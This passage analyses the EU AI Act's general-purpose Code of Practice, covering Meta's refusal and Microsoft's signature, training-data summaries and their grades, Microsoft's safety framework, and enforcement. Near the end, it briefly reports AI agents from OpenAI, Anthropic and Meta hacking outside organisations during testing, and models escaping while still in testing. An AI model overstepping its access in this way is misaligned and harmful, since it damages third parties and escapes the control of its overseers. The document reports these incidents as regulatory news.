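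Meta had released its main models with their parameters open to download, and in February 2025 Kaplan said that the draft Code would add "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models", as Agence Europe reported. The safety chapter is awkward for a company that releases open models, because the company cannot recall a model once others have copied it. However, Kaplan was talking about the second draft and did not mention open models in July. Mistral also publishes open models, and it was the first to sign.

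Several analysts pointed to copyright. In *EU's new AI code of practice could set regulatory standard* (Gross, 2025), technology consultant Yelena Ambartsumian said that companies probably differed most over the copyright chapter, because many American developers had trained on pirated books. Another consultant, Jeff Le, thought that copyright worried Meta in particular as it tried to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Authors had sued Meta in the United States over its training data, but authors had also sued Anthropic, which signed the copyright chapter. Copyright exposure may have made Meta more reluctant to sign, but it does not distinguish the companies that signed from those that refused.

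Microsoft and Meta differed much more visibly in their relations with Brussels. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would work with President Trump to push back on countries trying to rein in social media platforms (Euronews, 2025). Kaplan said in February that the US administration was prepared to defend American technology companies and that Meta would make sure the administration understood what the company experienced in Europe (Deccan Herald, 2025). Smith promised that spring that Microsoft would obey European law.

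Nemitz and Oueslati concluded that US companies were refusing to sign in order to signal support for their government. They pointed out that Meta had announced its refusal in February, months before the text was final. The timing supports this conclusion but does not prove it, because Kaplan had said that Meta would not sign the Code in its form at the time, which left room to reconsider. An EU official also told Euronews (2025) in May that there was no sense that American companies were pulling back because of the change of administration.

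Resentment over fines is a less convincing explanation for Meta's refusal. Digital Watch's *White House condemns EU fines on Apple and Meta* describes the €200 million fine the Commission imposed on Meta under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. But the Commission imposed it in April, two months after Meta first refused to sign the code.

Political strategy is therefore the best-documented explanation for Meta's refusal to sign, supported mostly by its executives' own statements. But it explains Meta's tone better than the decision itself. Google's Walker was nearly as hostile in February, when he called the Code a "step in the wrong direction", according to GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*, yet Google signed every chapter five months later.

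## What Microsoft has published and what regulators have done since

Microsoft's signature covers the models that Microsoft itself provides, mainly the Phi family of small models, which anyone can download, and the newer MAI family, which its AI division develops. It doesn't cover the OpenAI models in many Microsoft products. OpenAI signed separately and publishes its own training-content summaries, so a company that buys a Microsoft assistant running on an OpenAI model relies on OpenAI's commitments for that model.

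Microsoft's public documents do not establish whether any MAI model poses systemic risk, which determines whether the Code's safety chapter applies in practice. The best candidate is MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model. It has 35 billion active parameters (those used at any one time), according to WinBuzzer's *Training Details For Microsoft New In-House AI Models*, and Microsoft puts its training data at "more than 10 trillion tokens". A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 10 trillion tokens would need about 2 × 10^24 operations (FLOP), a fifth of the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The model would cross the threshold at about 48 trillion tokens, which Microsoft's figure does not rule out. The estimate also excludes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and reward that can use a lot of computing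 power.

### Two models and two deadlines

Phi-4 came out on 12 December 2024, before the duties for model providers began, so Microsoft has until 2 August 2027 to publish its training-content summary. MAI-Thinking-1 came out on 2 June 2026 and reached the EU market on 12 August 2026. It gets no transition period, because the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) requires providers to complete the form before placing a model on the market. Microsoft dated the model's summary 12 August, the day of placement. The ten weeks between the model's first release and its EU release may reflect a limited launch, since WinBuzzer described it as still in private preview after its announcement.

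In its Phi-4 data summary of 24 November 2025, Microsoft (2025) reports between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens of training text. It describes the sources only by type: filtered public documents, synthetic "textbook-like" material, acquired academic books, question-and-answer sets and chat data. About 8% of the data is multilingual.

The document names no public dataset and has no section on web crawling. Microsoft confirms that it used synthetic data but not which model generated it. Microsoft did not say whether it had obtained unlicensed private datasets from third parties. It replied that it could not provide the information "due to unavailability of the underlying data", and gave loss and corruption as examples of such unavailability. This answer is strange because the model was less than a year old. None of these gaps breaches the Act yet, because Microsoft can still replace the document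 before August 2027.

Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is much more informative. It names GitHub, Wikipedia and Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages) as sources. It also identifies Microsoft's crawler as Bingbot, which collected pages from February 2024 to December 2025 for both search and training.

Microsoft also discloses that it used conversations from consumer Copilot users who had not opted out. It filtered out identifying information, then used the conversations as prompts for reinforcement learning and to train the internal models that score answers. It did not train MAI-Thinking-1 to imitate Copilot's logged replies. The synthetic training data came from earlier internal versions of the model.

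The largest omission is the list of websites. The template calls for the top 10% of crawled domain names, though *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that developers could not tell whether to count them separately for text, images and other content or all together. Microsoft describes the domains by kind, such as news outlets, blogs and online shops, and says many are Chinese or Japanese, but it names none, so a newspaper cannot learn from the summary whether Microsoft trained on its articles.

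Microsoft also keeps its data suppliers confidential and does not specify which edition of Common Crawl it used. On illegal content, it writes only that it follows "applicable laws and best practices". In the summary, Microsoft dates the latest training data to July 2026, a month after the model's release. It may have trained the model further before bringing it to Europe, but it does not explain the discrepancy in the summary.

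Microsoft also uses the summary to describe how it respects copyright. It answers "Yes" when asked whether it has signed the Code, and says its crawlers obey robots.txt and certain tags that website owners can add to their pages. The tags matter because a publisher that blocks Bingbot altogether also keeps its pages out of Bing's search index.

Microsoft excludes sites on the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets. The Code's commitment covers sites that European courts and authorities have identified, so using the American list does not show that Microsoft fully meets the commitment.

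### How outside researchers graded the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has graded these documents since January 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the template into eight parts and checks each summary against 242 criteria. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade covers whether people can find and understand the information, and so use it to exercise their rights.

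The researchers found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none when *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* appeared in Tech Policy Press that spring. The total reached 39 in the week after enforcement began and has since grown to 80, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab has graded 64 of them. Its results for selected models are below.

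| Model | Provider | Signed the Code | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | Yes | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | No | A | A+ |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | Microsoft | Yes | C+ | C |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Yes | C+ | C |
| MAI-Image-2 | Microsoft | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | Safety and security only | C | C |
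| Muse Spark | Meta | No | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Yes | D | F |

Signing the Code makes little visible difference to the grades, which is unsurprising because the Act requires the summary whether or not a developer has signed. Size matters more, with small developers that publish their data openly getting the best grades and large companies mostly getting about a C.

Microsoft does better on coverage than on detail. Twenty of the 80 summaries are for its models, including old ones such as Phi-1, whose summaries are not due until 2027. The lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that it believes should have them. Fourteen of these are Google's and only one, VITRA, is Microsoft's. The lab has not yet graded MAI-Thinking-1.

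Phi-4 has the lowest grades of all. The AI Accountability Lab's *Phi-4* (2026) gave it 33.3% for transparency and 24.54% for usefulness. The researchers graded a file called "data_summary_card.md" from the model's repository, which has a structure close to the template but different numbering and missing sections. They doubted whether Microsoft meant it as its legal summary, but graded it anyway because readmight take it for the official one.

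The doubt is reasonable because the file contains questions that the Commission's template lacks, such as ones about patents and trademarks. California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, covers these topics too, so Microsoft may have written the file mainly for California. The lab also misread a question about personal data as one about public data, and criticised Microsoft for answering it with a statement on personal information. Microsoft's answer was relevant but evasive.

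The low grade is therefore good evidence that the file gives rights holders very little information, but not that Microsoft is breaking the Act. The lab's complaints about newer summaries carry more weight, because the law already requires those. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. It also criticised Microsoft for writing that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether Microsoft did.

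### The dispute over "clean" data

At Build, its 2026 developer conference, Microsoft promoted its MAI models as trained on clean and commercially licensed data. Developer Simon Willison then read the technical material for MAI-Thinking-1 and found that the training data included 24.2 billion Common Crawl pages after filtering. He wanted to know more about what Microsoft meant by "appropriately licensed".

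WinBuzzer reported Microsoft as saying that its crawler respects robots.txt and related opt-out controls. WinBuzzer objected that an opt-out differs from a licence, since a licence records permission before use while an opt-out requires every publisher to refuse. Microsoft had not separately explained how the web pages fitted its promise of licensed data.

WinBuzzer was right about the marketing, but the AI Act does not require a licence for every page. EU copyright law generally lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out. Microsoft could therefore have described its data misleadingly to customers and still comply with the law.

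The Code's crawler rules apply only to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run for it, so they don't cover Common Crawl, which collects its archive independently. Microsoft's reply about its own crawler therefore doesn't establish whether Common Crawl respected the same opt-outs. In its August summary, Microsoft wrote that it had filtered crawled data using "point-in-time robots.txt", but it did not say whether this included the Common Crawl pages.

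### Microsoft's safety framework before and after the Code

Microsoft published a framework for its most capable models five months before the Code was final, and revised it a year later. In both versions, Microsoft first screens a model with general tests of skills such as reasoning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses it in more depth and rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft must bring a high or critical rating down to medium before release, and promises to pause development if it cannot.

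The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) tracked three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy, which includes doing AI research. The February 2026 version adds loss of control and harmful manipulation. In its change log, Microsoft names the Code, along with laws in New York and California, as the background to the update.

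| | February 2025 | February 2026 | The Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and harmful manipulation | Not tracked | Tracked, without risk levels | Must assess both against acceptance criteria |
| Models that Microsoft must screen | Those above 10^26 FLOP or expected to have frontier capabilities | Those that laws such as the AI Act treat as frontier models | Systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
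| Testing by outsiders | As appropriate | Depends on the model's risk; Microsoft's internal experts decide | Required before release, with two exceptions |
| Repeat of deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to the model's risk | Reports on the most capable models updated every six months, with exceptions |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Normally every year |

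By tying its screening to the AI Act, Microsoft in effect lowered its fixed computing threshold tenfold. The screening now also covers models that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the original training compute, the same fraction that the Commission uses to decide when a modifier becomes a provider. But Microsoft relaxed the timetables for reviewing the framework and for repeating deeper assessments.

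The two new risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, are still mostly placeholders. Microsoft describes what would count as low, medium, high or critical for each of the three original capabilities, but for the new risks it writes that it is still researching how to evaluate models and set acceptance criteria. The Code requires such criteria from a provider that releases a systemic-risk model, so the published framework would not be enough for such a release. Microsoft may have given the AI Office a fuller version, since the Code does not require it to publish the whole document.

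Microsoft's change in approach to harmful manipulation is the clearest sign that the Code influenced its policy. In April 2025 the company asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the list of systemic risks, and ten months later it was tracking that risk. It has kept part of its old argument, though, writing that such risks "often stem from specific model deployments and interaction contexts".

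Microsoft has moved less on outside testing. Its framework requires the people who decide whether to involve outsiders to be independent of the team that builds the model, but they still work for Microsoft, so the framework falls short of the Code here.

### The Taskforce, the signatory list and the softer Act

Signing also gave Microsoft access to the Signatory Taskforce, which first met on 30 January 2026. According to the European Commission, the AI Office chairs the taskforce to help signatories apply the Code consistently. This could matter a lot because the Code often uses terms such as "appropriate" and "as necessary", and members can discuss with the regulator what those terms require.

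The list of full signatories shrank from 26 on 1 August 2025 to 21 in September 2026. Lawise, Cyber Institute and AI Alignment Solutions are no longer on it, while Microsoft and the other large developers remain. The Commission does not explain the departures on its page, but the list now seems to consist more of companies that develop models.

Microsoft called for a simpler AI Act when it signed, and the EU softened the law the following year. Reuters (2026) reported that critics saw the provisional deal of 7 May 2026 as "Europe caving in to Big Tech". This complaint was about the industry in general, so it doesn't show what Microsoft asked for after signing. The delay to the high-risk rules could help Microsoft as a seller of AI products, but its duties as a model provider stayed the same.

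### Enforcement since August 2026

In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office collected information from model providers and held technical discussions with them, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers began.

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described these requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It separately sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

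Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. Microsoft had already published many summaries, which makes it a less obvious target for the copyright questions, but it could still have received a request. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

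The most public enforcement has concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked outside organisations. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them.

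*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed since. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as early as that month. Both companies had signed every chapter of the Code, so signing does not protect a company after a serious incident. Microsoft does not feature in these reports.

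In an open letter that Uuk summarised, several civil society groups asked the EU to enforce the Code fully and to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. Such checks would help with Microsoft too, since outsiders currently have to rely on the company's own account of whether a model needs closer assessment.

### How Meta has fared without signing

Meta has to show compliance in its own way, but only part of this is public. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Muse Spark, Meta answers "No" when asked whether it has signed the Code. It refers readers to a web developer page for the names of its crawlers, the sites they visited and the opt-outs they respect.

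Meta's summary is vaguer than Microsoft's for MAI-Thinking-1, which at least names Microsoft's crawler and three public sources. The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gave Meta 53.61% for transparency and 48.64% for usefulness. But many signatories have almost the same grades as Meta, so the difference from Microsoft may have little to do with the Code. Meta would send its technical documentation and any safety reports to the AI Office, so the public cannot compare them with Microsoft's.

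In July 2026 Meta signed the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) notes that this does not reverse Meta's refusal to sign the general-purpose code.

The Commission warned in 2025 that companies outside the Code might face closer scrutiny. There is no public sign so far that Meta has, even though it had a safety incident of its own. The Next Web reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model hacked an outside service during testing, and blamed a testing supplier that had left systems online with safeguards disabled. The Commission may still have questioned Meta privately. Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it had received a request in August.

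Refusing to sign has not freed Meta from the Code's contents either. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have either signed the Code or complied with "its three chapters another way". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and this is his reading of the requests. If he is right, the AI Office is now using the Code as the benchmark the Commission said in 2025 it would be.
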